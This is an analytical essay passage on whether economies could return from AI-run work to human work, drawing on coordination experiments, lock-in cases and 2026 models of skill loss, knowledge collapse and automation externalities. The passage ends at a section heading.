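The Dutch return to counting ballots by hand required polling staff to sort and count, which almost anyone can learn, so a short training session could make up for years without practice. Judging a business loan takes much longer to learn. If most loan officers still have to be trained, banks cannot have enough of them by next year, even if a supervisor orders it. The Dutch example therefore applies best to AI-run work that is simple to teach or that enough people still practise.

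Voting is also occasional. The Netherlands holds about one election a year, so municipalities can borrow civil servants and recruit volunteers for a night or a few days. A bank, by contrast, needs its loan officers every working day. Even for elections, finding enough people has become hard in some places, which suggests that returning everyday work to humans would require a much more secure supply of workers.

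Municipalities do not compete for voters either. People don't move to another town because it counts votes faster, and no foreign election service can take over a slow town's ballots. But if a country ordered its lenders to return to human work, they could lose customers to lenders abroad that still used AI and were not bound by the order.

LIBOR is the better guide when a change has to happen in several countries. Their regulators worked towards the same goal, and legislators dealt with the contracts that regulators could not fix. When LIBOR's publication stopped, firms everywhere had to use something else, but no comparable step would end AI-run lending, because many companies supply AI and some models run on a lender's own computers. Countries would have to agree on which uses to end and then check that firms had complied.

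The motives also differ. Dutch voting machines and LIBOR both had flaws that made people doubt their results, which gave governments a strong reason to act. Governments might never have such a reason to abandon an AI system that works well. Sweden's case is closer to that, since its digital payments work well on ordinary days and the concern is about emergencies. The country responded by requiring a limited service that people can use at any time, while leaving most businesses free to refuse cash.

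An AI outage could resemble the Change Healthcare attack if many organisations relied on the same supplier. They would all need human staff or another supplier in the same week, even those that had successfully tested their own fallback. A test by one hospital or bank can show that its staff know what to do, but testing whether the whole system could cope would require several organisations to switch to their fallbacks together, along with the insurers, brokers or other partners that have to accept the work.

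## What does it take to move a group out of a shared bad choice?

When no single authority can decide for everyone, members of a group need another way to leave a shared system together. Some may refuse to leave alone but be willing to pay for everyone to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured how much American college students who used TikTok or Instagram would need to be paid to leave alone, and how much they would pay for everyone to leave.

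### The price of leaving alone and of leaving together

The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 with 371 students who used TikTok and 235 who used Instagram. Each student accepted or refused a series of payments for giving up the platform for four weeks. A computer would later draw a payment at random, and a selected student who had accepted a lower sum would receive the drawn amount for leaving, so students had nothing to gain by misstating the lowest payment they would accept.

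| Average per user, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the researchers had asked all other participants to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the user would pay for all participants to leave, including the user | $24 | $6 |

In all, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have been better off, by their own valuation, if nobody at their university used the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues' model also gives the cost of being left out:

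value of using the platform = value of its existence − value of being a non-user

The average TikTok user would be $55 worse off leaving alone but $24 better off if everyone left, a difference of $79. For Instagram, the difference is $53. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that among users who wanted their whole network to leave, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. It found no such trap for navigation apps, which only 5% of respondents wanted to do without.

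These results look more like an externality than a coordination problem. About 70% of users wanted payment to leave even when the researchers had asked the other participants to leave too, so a joint exit would probably not have lasted. Bursztyn and colleagues also compare the trap to a prisoner's dilemma. But students estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students, so many friends would have stayed. If those friends had left as well, more students might have been content to stay away.

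The exact sums are less certain than the gap between them. The researchers would carry out the joint exit only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and the recruiting company's panel covered an average of 7%. Even so, students in the Instagram study put the chance of a joint exit at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. Many users also declined to take part, and 39% of the Instagram users who declined preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

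A bank that gave up AI on its own would lose profit rather than contact with friends, so the dollar figures don't apply to lending. But a supervisor could use the same method, asking banks how much they would need to be paid to go back to loan officers while other banks kept AI, and how much they would pay or need to be paid if all banks went back. A bank that demanded money in the first case and offered it in the second would be willing to reverse but unable to do so on its own.

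### Raising the reward after a group has failed

Cooper and Brandts (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether money could rescue groups that had already settled on a bad outcome. Four people formed a firm whose output depended on whoever worked least, as on an assembly line. In each of 30 rounds, each person chose an effort E of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5E + B × (lowest effort in the firm)

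The bonus, B, was 6 for the first ten rounds. Each person earned 240 if all four chose an effort of 40, and 200 if all chose 0. But a person who raised their effort from 0 to 10 lost 50 if anyone stayed at 0, and gained only 10 if the other three followed. So going first was worthwhile only for someone more than five-sixths sure that all three would follow. In 38 firms, the lowest effort in the tenth round was 0.

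The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. Each increase led to more effort, but the largest worked no better than the smallest (Brandts 2009, *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*). This is surprising, because with a bonus of 14, a person needed only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being followed for raising their effort to be worthwhile. The number of people who responded strongly at once predicted success better than the size of the bonus. Ten rounds after the increase, the average lowest effort was about 16 in firms where one person had immediately raised their effort by two steps or more, and 30 in firms where all four had.

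Some groups kept their gains after the bonus was cut. In one treatment, the experimenters raised the bonus to 14 and then cut it back to 6. Eight of the ten firms were above zero before the cut. Ten rounds later, four of those eight were still at the same level and four had fallen. A temporary subsidy can therefore produce a lasting return to the better choice, but it may have to continue until members trust one another to keep making it.

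Information also made a difference. In related work that Brandts describes, a higher bonus was much less likely to succeed when people saw only their firm's lowest effort and not each colleague's. Similarly, a lender that sees only industry totals may miss the first few rivals that start rehiring loan officers. In another experiment, firms reached higher effort when managers and employees had more ways to exchange messages.

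### Tipping out of a harmful norm

The assembly line is an extreme case because one person can hold back everyone else. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studies groups that could change once enough members had moved. The 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In every round a computer paired the members at random, and each chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so it became the norm. Then members' payoffs switched one by one until everyone would have earned more if the group had moved to green.

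Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was higher for the one whose colour was less popular. The tipping threshold is the share of the group that must abandon blue before the rest gain by following:

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Here b is the extra benefit of the preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. The threshold is 30% of the group when b is 40% of p, and 43% when b is 14% of p. The model predicted that groups would rarely escape when the threshold was above about 35%.

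| Condition | Groups that escaped, out of six |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 23% | 5 |
| Threshold of 30% | 6 |
| Threshold of 43% | 0 |
| Members set the penalty, and so the threshold, themselves | 1 |
| 43%, with a poll of members' preferences | 5 |
| 43%, with public information about which colour most people would prefer in each round | 4 |
| 43%, in groups of ten | 3 |
| 43%, with a reward for the four who chose the eventual winner longest | 3 |
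| 43%, with instant news of others' choices | 1 |

With only six groups per condition, the difference between three and four escapes means little, but the difference between none and five is hard to attribute to chance. The poll result is the most useful because the poll let members see that the others also wanted to move, without changing anyone's payoff. Showing members each other's choices instantly worked badly, perhaps because would-be leaders quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue.

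When members could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a changeover, even though lowering it would have made escape easier. They were especially likely to raise it after paying large penalties. Firms that write their own industry's technical standards might also tighten them just as some members are trying to leave.

Leaders usually lost money. Even in groups that escaped, most early movers would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue throughout. Andreoni and colleagues found that early movers tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. A bank's directors answer to shareholders, so they may be less free than a student in a laboratory to lose money by moving first.

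### Groups that left the worse choice without help

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). The title refers to the standard keyboard layout, the best-known supposed example of an inferior technology that survived because it came first. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, they found that the market always goes to the superior platform. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's explanation that a laboratory lets researchers know which platform is worse and control its head start.

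In one set of experiments, each market had four people, two of each type, such as buyers and sellers. People earned more on a platform with more of the other type and less if the other person of their own type was there too. In one version, everyone spent five rounds on the worse platform and then chose freely for ten. After access fees, each person earned 7 if all four stayed and 9 if all four moved. The groups moved even though anyone who moved alone earned only 1.

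Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, also found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. These markets had four or eight members, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*. These results are direct counterexamples to the idea that people stay with a worse arrangement whenever leaving by themselves would make them worse off.

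Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment and got the same result. Within a few rounds of free choice, the better platform had more than 80% of the users. They then raised one payoff from 8 to 19, the amount a person earned by staying on the worse platform when the other member of their type had left but both trading partners remained. No group could settle in that position, because the person who had left would gain by coming back. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30%. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to people repeating choices that had once paid them well. Unlike Hossain and Morgan, they also found that an early monopoly by the worse platform reduced later moves to the better one.

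Banks could face a similar temptation. If one of two rival banks went back to using loan officers while brokers still wanted instant answers, the other could take all the brokers' business. Its extra profit would not last if the brokers later changed too, but it could be enough to keep a joint return from starting.

Bozzo (2009) objects that Hossain and Morgan's groups did not face the kind of increasing returns that the economist Paul David had in mind in his account of QWERTY. The objection is partly right. The groups did have a coordination problem, since anyone who switched alone saw their earnings fall from 7 to 1. But that problem never got worse, whereas in Arthur's model each new adopter widens the dominant technology's lead.

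QWERTY itself is a poor example of lock-in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had shown the rival Dvorak layout to be much better. A wartime US Navy study that favoured Dvorak had treated its two groups of typists differently, and August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, seems to have been involved in the study. A government study in 1956 found that retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY. If this is right, typists may have kept QWERTY because changing was not worth the trouble. Likewise, anyone who claims a sector is stuck with AI must first show that the human alternative would be better.

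### How the experiments differ from delegation to AI

Escape was easier in the laboratory than it would be in an economy. Participants could change platform or colour with a click, and switching was as easy after twenty rounds as after one. To switch back, banks would need trained loan officers, who become scarcer the longer AI does the work. A bad round cost a student a few dollars, whereas a bank that moved too early could fail. In the platform experiments, everyone agreed which outcome was better, but banks, borrowers and former loan officers may not agree about AI.

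Other features of the experiments made escape harder. Most participants could not talk, sign contracts or ask a regulator for help. In the assembly-line experiments, one reluctant person could spoil everyone's effort, whereas in the coordination example only 41 of the 100 lenders need to return together. That share is close to the 43% threshold at which none of Andreoni and colleagues' groups escaped without help, but the lenders' earnings are invented, so the similarity can't be used as a forecast. None of these experiments included a foreign rival that could take the group's customers while it was changing over.

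### Guarantees, targeted subsidies and common deadlines

The best way to move a group depends on what keeps it in place. A guarantee addresses the fear of switching alone. Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt's *Adoption Externalities as Public Goods* (1983) proposes that a government promise to compensate people who adopt a new standard if too few others join them. If everyone believes the promise, everyone joins and the government pays nothing.

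In the coordination example, a lender's earnings fall from 10 to 6 if it is the only one to switch from AI back to people. Suppose a fund guarantees that every lender that switches back will earn slightly more than AI-run lenders are earning at the time. Each lender then does better by switching back, however many others do. Once 41 have switched, they earn more than the AI-run lenders even without the fund's help, so the fund owes them nothing.

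The guarantee can still cost money if lenders doubt it or cannot find staff. The cost would be highest if the return stalled at 20 lenders. Each would earn 7.2, compared with 9.2 for an AI-run lender, and the fund would pay out about 40 a year. The fund also needs a way to separate losses caused by moving early from those caused by bad management, perhaps by using industry averages instead of each lender's accounts.

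In the externality example, an AI-run lender always earns 2 more than a human-run one. The fund would therefore owe each returning lender 2 every year, or 200 a year once all had returned, and a guarantee meant to cost nothing would become a permanent subsidy. If the fund charged all lenders for it, those that had returned would get their money back and those that used AI would not, so the charge would in effect penalize AI use.

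A government with a small budget could instead pay selected members. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner, 2012) analyses which members to choose. In its model, members differ and none is sure whether the joint effort will succeed. The government can move the group for the least money by subsidising members whose participation helps others a lot but who depend little on what others do. Members who depend heavily on others have more reason to follow once success looks likely, so paying them achieves less.

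In lending, a good target might be a large investor that buys loans from many banks. If it agreed to accept files signed by a loan officer, all those banks would find it easier to return to using loan officers, and the investor might hardly care how many did. A small bank that gets all its customers through brokers would be a poor target. Andreoni and colleagues' reward for early movers did not test this kind of targeting, because it went to whoever moved first and every group member had the same effect on the others.

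A targeted subsidy has no such knock-on effect when the problem is an externality. Paying one large lender to give up AI reduces the harm to the others, but they still earn more by using AI, so each would need its own payment for as long as it was to go without AI.

A common deadline spares everyone from having to go first. LIBOR contracts kept growing through years of warnings, and firms began switching in earnest only when the benchmark had an end date. In a coordination problem, a credible date may need little enforcement, because each lender wants to return if it expects the others to. The date must be firm, or lenders may keep waiting, but it must also leave enough time for training. In the earlier example of scarce loan officers, a three-year deadline would leave most of the 100 lenders without enough staff.

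If the problem is an externality, a deadline would work only as the start of a permanent rule with inspections and penalties. A poll would do even less, because it might show that every lender wanted to go back to using people together, but each would still earn more by staying with AI. The measures that can work, such as a legal requirement to use people or a tax on automation, change the payoff permanently.

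### Would people see the problem coming and act together?

A common reply to worries about irreversible delegation is that people would foresee a bad outcome and prevent it, especially with advice from capable AI systems. The platform experiments partly support this. Small groups who could see that another arrangement was better for everyone usually moved to it, even though they could not talk to one another.

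Andreoni and colleagues' experiment tests the reply more directly. Everyone knew that preferences were shifting towards green and how fast, yet none of the six groups with a 43% threshold escaped unaided. A likely reason, suggested by the review *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, is that people who move early often lose out, even when others share their reasons to change. Most groups escaped when a poll or clearer public information showed members that others agreed with them.

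AI could help by running confidential surveys of firms, estimating how many must move together, or drafting an agreement that takes effect only when enough have signed. None of the experiments tested these uses. These tools would help most when firms face a coordination problem, because an agreement among enough of them could then last without enforcement.

The reply is much weaker for an externality. Most of the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study already wanted everyone to leave but kept using it. Better predictions would not change a student's reason to stay while friends do, or a lender's reason to keep a profitable AI system. Foresight could still lead people to support a binding rule, as it may have for the Dutch campaigners who wanted paper ballots. But someone must have the authority to impose that rule on every competitor.

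The group also has to foresee the problem early enough. The students could act on a change of mind in the next round, but lenders could do so only if they had kept training people during the years when AI was working well and skipping the training saved each lender money.

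## What do models of skill loss say about a population's return from AI?

If a group waits too long to return to human work, its members may have forgotten how to do it. Several models published in 2026 describe this process mathematically. In most of them, people can keep using AI even after it has lost the advantage that led them to adopt it, an effect called hysteresis. The models differ in how much skill people must lose before this happens.

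### A population of imitators

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large population of people who do the same task, which could be judging loan applications. Each person either works unaided or uses AI, and each has a skill, s, between 0 and 1. Unaided work pays s. Work with AI pays

b − c·x

where b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when many people produce similar work. Lambiotte first sets c to 0, so that AI pays everyone b.

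Skill, s, runs from 0 for a beginner to 1 for an expert. People who work unaided gain skill at the rate λ(1 − s), and AI users lose it at the rate λs. The unit of time is the average interval between one person's decisions about whether to use AI, and λ is 0.2 in the reference case. If people reconsider once a week on average, a beginner who works unaided for five weeks reaches a skill of 0.63, while an expert who uses AI for five weeks falls to 0.37.

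At each decision, a person looks at one colleague at random. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

½ + (β/2) × (colleague's pay − own pay)

where β, the strength of the response to pay, is 0.8. An AI user who earns 0.6 and meets an expert who earns 1 will switch with a probability of 66%. But the new non-user then earns according to their own skill, which may have almost vanished.

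A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, because a lone AI user must earn more than the experts for the habit to spread. Going back is harder because a lone non-user among long-term AI users starts with no skill. While relearning, they win over AI users at the rate ½[1 + β(s − b)] and return to AI themselves at the rate ½[1 + β(b − s)].

If non-users' skill, averaged over the time they work unaided, is above b, each converts more than one AI user before giving up. The converts do the same, and the population returns to working without AI. If the average is below b, each generation of non-users is smaller than the last and the attempt fails. A higher b also makes people give up sooner, which leaves them less time to learn.

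In the reference case, the population returns from AI only if b is below about 0.32. When b is 0.6, each non-user converts about 0.57 AI users on average. Lambiotte checked the threshold by simulating 20 unskilled non-users among 10,000 AI users. The non-users' chance of spreading disappeared at a b between 0.30 and 0.34.

Skill loss accounts for the whole gap between the two thresholds, since both would be 1 without it. The speed of forgetting does not affect the threshold for return, because lone non-users start with no skill however quickly they lost it. Doubling the speed of relearning, however, raises that threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. In a mixed population, faster forgetting lowers the share of AI users needed for everyone else to switch to AI.

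The population is stuck largely because its members give up practising early. When b is 0.6, a person who started with no skill and kept practising would earn more than an AI user after about four and a half weeks, and would have made up their earlier losses after about eleven. Anyone who planned a few months ahead would therefore gain by returning, whatever the others did. By contrast, the lone lender in the coordination example loses 4 every year as long as the others use AI. Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost, and in this model a single organisation could cover it by supporting its staff while they relearned.

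### Who holds the remaining skill

Two populations can have the same share of AI users and the same average skill and still end up in opposite states. Suppose that b is 0.6 and that 7,000 of 10,000 people use AI. In both populations 6,000 people are experts and the rest have no skill. If all 3,000 non-users are experts, along with 3,000 of the AI users, the population returns to unaided work. If only 600 of the non-users are experts, and the other 5,400 experts use AI, everyone ends up using AI. (The head counts are worked out from the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations.)

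The difference arises because people copy colleagues who earn well. An expert who works unaided shows others that they can earn well without AI, while an expert who uses AI earns the same as any other AI user and is also losing skill. In this example, a unit of skill held by a non-user affects the outcome about three times as much as one held by an AI user. A regulator who knew only how many loan officers used AI and their average skill could not tell whether the sector was moving toward AI use or away from it.

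Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, reached related results a month earlier with a very similar model. If everyone had the population's average skill, both widespread and rare AI use would be stable when the benefit of AI was between 0.33 and 0.92, on a scale where the benefit of expert work is 1. But people who keep working unaided stay more skilled than average. When the model tracks each person's skill, and people change their habits about as slowly as their skills adapt, the range shrinks to 0.79 to 0.96. Models that track only average skill can therefore make a return from AI look much harder than it is.

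The same persistence can split the population into experts and people who can't work without AI. Frigerio and colleagues also find that more varied AI output makes a return to unaided work harder. When AI-assisted work is all alike, it loses value as more people produce it, so some of them go back to working without AI. In one comparison, more varied output weakened this effect, and the population returned only once the benefit of AI fell to 0.65, rather than 0.79.

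### How long a temporary advantage must last

AI might have a large advantage for only a few months, for instance while suppliers charge low prices to attract customers. Lambiotte simulates this by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a time and then returning it to 0.6. In these simulations, people make 2% of their decisions at random, so a few people are always using each way of working.

When the advantage lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI afterwards. At 16 units, 30% stayed, and at 17, all did. If people reconsider once a week, the critical period is about four months.

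The critical period is longer when people forget more slowly. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a curve to an older meta-analysis of skill decay and estimated that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill in about 48 days. That rate of forgetting is half the rate in Lambiotte's reference case, and it gives a critical period of 21 weeks.

Weeks may be the wrong unit for an organisation, however. The reference case would apply equally well to banks that review their use of AI once a year and whose staff adapt over five years instead of five weeks. The temporary advantage would then have to last about 16 years. The model shows that there is a critical period and that it depends on how fast people forget, but Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the length of that period in any real sector is unknown.

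### The height of the barrier and the capacity to cross it

A bank that wants to return needs people who can do the work, but it also has to rewrite contracts, move offices and persuade brokers to accept the change. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, represents these two difficulties separately. A worker, firm or research team follows a routine, and a barrier of height ΔV separates it from a better one. The barrier includes coordination costs, existing infrastructure and specialisation. The ability to cross it is "adaptive capacity", z, which lies between 0 and 1. The rate of escape from the old routine is roughly proportional to

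exp(−κΔV/(Dz))

where κ is the pull of the existing routine and D is the strength of experimentation. Halving capacity thus slows the escape about as much as doubling the barrier. If κΔV/D is 1, the expression is 0.35 at a capacity of 0.95 and only 0.007 at a capacity of 0.2. An organisation may not notice the loss, because familiar work requires no escape.

Capacity changes according to

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

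Here s is exploration, work such as diagnosing problems and testing alternatives. Exploration builds capacity at rate η, and unused capacity decays at rate ρ. The exponent γ is greater than 1 because rebuilding is easier where mentors and working routines survive. AI reduces exploration when it gives people finished answers, but can increase it by helping them compare ideas.

Battu's illustration sets η to 4, ρ to 1, γ to 2 and exploration without AI to 0.85. Once AI is gone, capacity holds steady where building and decay cancel out:

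4 × 0.85 × z(1 − z) = 0.15

The solutions are about 0.046 and 0.954, and the higher one is the healthy state. Without AI, an organisation's capacity recovers by itself from any point above the lower solution but keeps shrinking if it has fallen below it. Recovery therefore fails only after an organisation has lost more than 95% of its healthy capacity. At full AI use, losing that much takes more than seven times as long as completely unused capacity takes to halve.

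If capacity meant the number of loan officers, a bank that once had forty and stopped using AI completely could recover from two officers but not from one. If it kept using AI at 40% of full intensity, the recovery threshold would rise to about 0.20, or eight officers. Above 58% intensity, capacity would eventually disappear wherever it started. The effect of continued AI use matters because Klarna and Ford both kept AI when they brought people back.

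The numbers are illustrative, so they aren't evidence that real organisations would recover from such deep losses. They do show that a model can contain a trap that an organisation is unlikely to fall into quickly. Separating the barrier from capacity is more useful than the threshold, because the two have different remedies. Common standards and lower switching costs reduce the barrier, while apprenticeships and regular practice rebuild capacity.

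### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim, that human skill collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level of capability. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate, and K is the capability of AI on the same scale as H. In the first equation, people learn by doing the work themselves and forget what they delegate. They learn slowly when they have little skill left, and the small constant ε, set to 0.01, lets them restart from nothing. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people, and the δ term represents social pressure, which makes delegation grow faster when others delegate too.

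Park and colleagues' threshold, a K of about 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, in which average skill at the end fell most steeply around that value. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them. The equations have no tipping point at 0.85, and full human skill with no delegation remains a stable state for every K below 1. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a skill of 0.95 with almost no delegation, people kept nearly all their skill at every K below 1. The threshold therefore depends on how skilled people are when AI is introduced, as well as on the AI itself.

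The calibration is also weak, because Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single measurement. For example, they get a rate of 0.02 a week from a 21% decline over 12 weeks. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one point, so these fits don't test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model. They also derive some of the declines loosely, treating a flight-simulator test that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of skill, and converting a correlation between satellite navigation and spatial memory into a 30% decline.

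A larger test uses 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries. The model fits them well with three parameters, but the test substitutes internet use for delegation and so leaves out the second equation, which is needed for the threshold. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the test cannot establish that internet use caused the decline in scores.

The equations don't support their most alarming conclusion, that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. A supplement says that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it, but solving the first equation with the same parameters gives about 92. Losing half of one's skill under full delegation takes 23 units, so recovery takes about four times as long as loss. That could still be too slow for a bank in a crisis, but in the model the loss isn't permanent.

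The simulations also suggest that regular practice helps. At a K of 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have less than a third of full skill.

### What researchers have measured

The evidence that people perform worse after relying on AI is stronger than the evidence for any of these thresholds. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without it. The decline disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. Frigerio and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which AI help with mathematics and reading improved people's work at the time but could make them perform worse later without it. They add that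 these findings do not yet establish lasting loss.

The students were still learning, so their results are most relevant to junior loan officers who never acquire the skill. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from endoscopy. According to Park and colleagues, the study by Budzyń and others followed 19 experienced endoscopists and found that their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower in relative terms after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy. This doesn't mean they lost a fifth of their skill. The study was also observational, so changes in patients or working conditions could explain part of the difference.

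Older research supports the idea that unused skills fade. The meta-analysis of 53 studies that Krakauer used found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Among airline pilots, recent practice at flying by hand predicted manual skill much better than total experience did. An organisation with many experienced employees may therefore have less usable skill than its staff records suggest.

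These studies mostly measure loss, whereas in Lambiotte's model, whether a population can return depends on how fast people relearn. To estimate that speed, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had used it for different lengths of time and follow their performance for months. Battu proposes a similar test, in which groups reach the same level of AI use by different routes. If the route made no difference to their later performance, a model with hysteresis would be unnecessary.

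### When the lost knowledge is shared

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model how a community loses shared knowledge. People need general knowledge, such as how small businesses fail, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a loan applicant's finances. When they study a case themselves, they learn about it and also add a little to the community's general knowledge. AI that gives good advice on the case removes much of their reason to study it, so that general knowledge shrinks.

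MIT's summary of the paper gives the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. Fixing it helps the engineer, while posting the solution on a public forum mainly helps others. People also have less reason to learn about particular cases as shared general knowledge declines, so they learn less. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, learning and knowledge decline together. In this model, AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate but worse off if it is very accurate.

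This is more of a system-wide problem than the loss of individual skill is. One bank that went back to human judgement would add very little to the common stock, and most of the benefit would go to others. If banks went back together, they could rebuild it. The paper's remedy follows a similar logic. It would impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents to raise the stock above the critical level, then permanently cap their accuracy.

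*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how sharply people cut their own learning when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also argues that the model wrongly assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and that the proposed remedy, a cap on AI's accuracy, is politically infeasible. The first objection is serious, because the risk of collapse is lower where people keep learning anyway, as in professions with compulsory training. The second seems only partly right. MIT's summary says knowledge from AI would make collapse less likely, but public knowledge would still erode unless AI's contribution was very strong. A cap would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, including on medical questions. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people know, which both the critique and MIT's summary favour, would be easier to defend.

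### Where the models put the obstacle

| Model | Main obstacle to a return | How other people's choices matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte; Frigerio and colleagues | Each person's lost skill | People copy one another, and AI may pay less as more people use it |
| Battu | Low capacity behind a fixed barrier | They do not change the barrier or the capacity |
| Park and colleagues | Lost skill | Social pressure encourages delegation |
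| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | A depleted stock of shared knowledge | Everyone draws on what others have learned |

In most of these models, the obstacle to return lies within the individual. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), for example, gives each person a stock of unaided ability and a stock of AI-assisted work that they could not reproduce or check. Krakauer's main model describes a single user, who loses competence when a tool is available more than 87% of the time and regains it only when availability falls below 38%. Krakauer then adds a population game in which the tool's availability depends on how many people have kept the skill, so both near-universal dependence and near-universal competence are stable.

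People can also pick up the habit of relying on AI from one another. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) treats the use of language models as an infection that passes between people, some of whom become persistently dependent. It proposes "cognitive immunization", or slowing the spread and making it easier for people to stop using the models. Contagion can explain why many people become dependent at once, but it does not by itself put a recovered person at a disadvantage for working differently from everyone else.

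Lambiotte's model leaves out AI-run standards, which would raise the payoff from AI as more people use it. In the model, that payoff stays the same or falls with wider use, and a fully skilled person always earns 1 from unaided work, even as the only skilled person left. But if brokers' software passed over slow lenders, relearning the skill would not make a loan officer's unaided work pay.

Suppose the model includes a term c, the amount by which AI's payoff is lower when everyone uses it than when one person does. The population then returns only if b is below c + 0.32, so crowding (a positive c) makes a return easier. If AI's payoff were instead 0.2 higher when everyone used it, c would be −0.2 and the threshold would fall from 0.32 to 0.12. If it were higher by 0.32 or more, the population would not return at any positive b.

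In these models, everyone can also relearn at once. In Lambiotte's model, each non-user regains skill at the same speed whether one person or 10,000 are practising, so training is an effective remedy. If teachers were scarce, as in the earlier example of the 100 lenders, the threshold for return would be lowest when the whole sector was trying to go back.

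## What do models of competition and collective decision assume about going back?

In models of skill loss, the obstacle to going back from AI is mostly within each person, while in models of competition and collective decision it depends on rivals' choices, the odds that a sector gets stuck, or who has the power to decide. Few of the latter models include a cost of going back, and most treat a firm's ability to return as independent of how many others are returning. Some papers also describe changes as "irreversible" even though firms could undo them at once under the papers' own equations.

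### Too much automation without any lock-in

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector of N identical firms whose workers are also customers of the sector. Each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to automate. An automated task saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the sector some sales, because the worker who did the task now has less to spend. This loss is

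ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits. Automation also gets harder as it spreads to less suitable tasks, at a rate k. A firm's profit per task is then

constant + sα − ℓā − (k/2)α²

where ā is the average automation rate in the sector.

When one firm automates another task, the lost sales fall on all N firms equally, so the firm itself bears only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the saving from one more task equals the cost to itself, s = ℓ/N + kα. This gives the equilibrium rate:

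α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss, ℓ. The cooperative rate is therefore lower:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of lost wages. With the wage set at 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If there are very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm automates 0.7/k of its tasks, twice the 0.35/k that would be best for all of them.

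If k is 1, the two rates are 70% and 35%. At 70%, lost sales and the cost of automating awkward tasks use up the entire saving, so firms earn no more than if none had automated. Workers lose 49% of their wage income, compared with 24.5% at the cooperative rate of 35%. These numbers are illustrative, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs quickly.

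In Banerjee and Wang's related model, keeping human teams can become more profitable as more firms do it, so a joint return to human teams could last. In the model discussed here, a firm loses the same sales to its rivals' layoffs whether or not it automates. Its most profitable rate of automation therefore doesn't depend on what other firms do, which makes the problem an externality.

### Why agreements fail and a tax works

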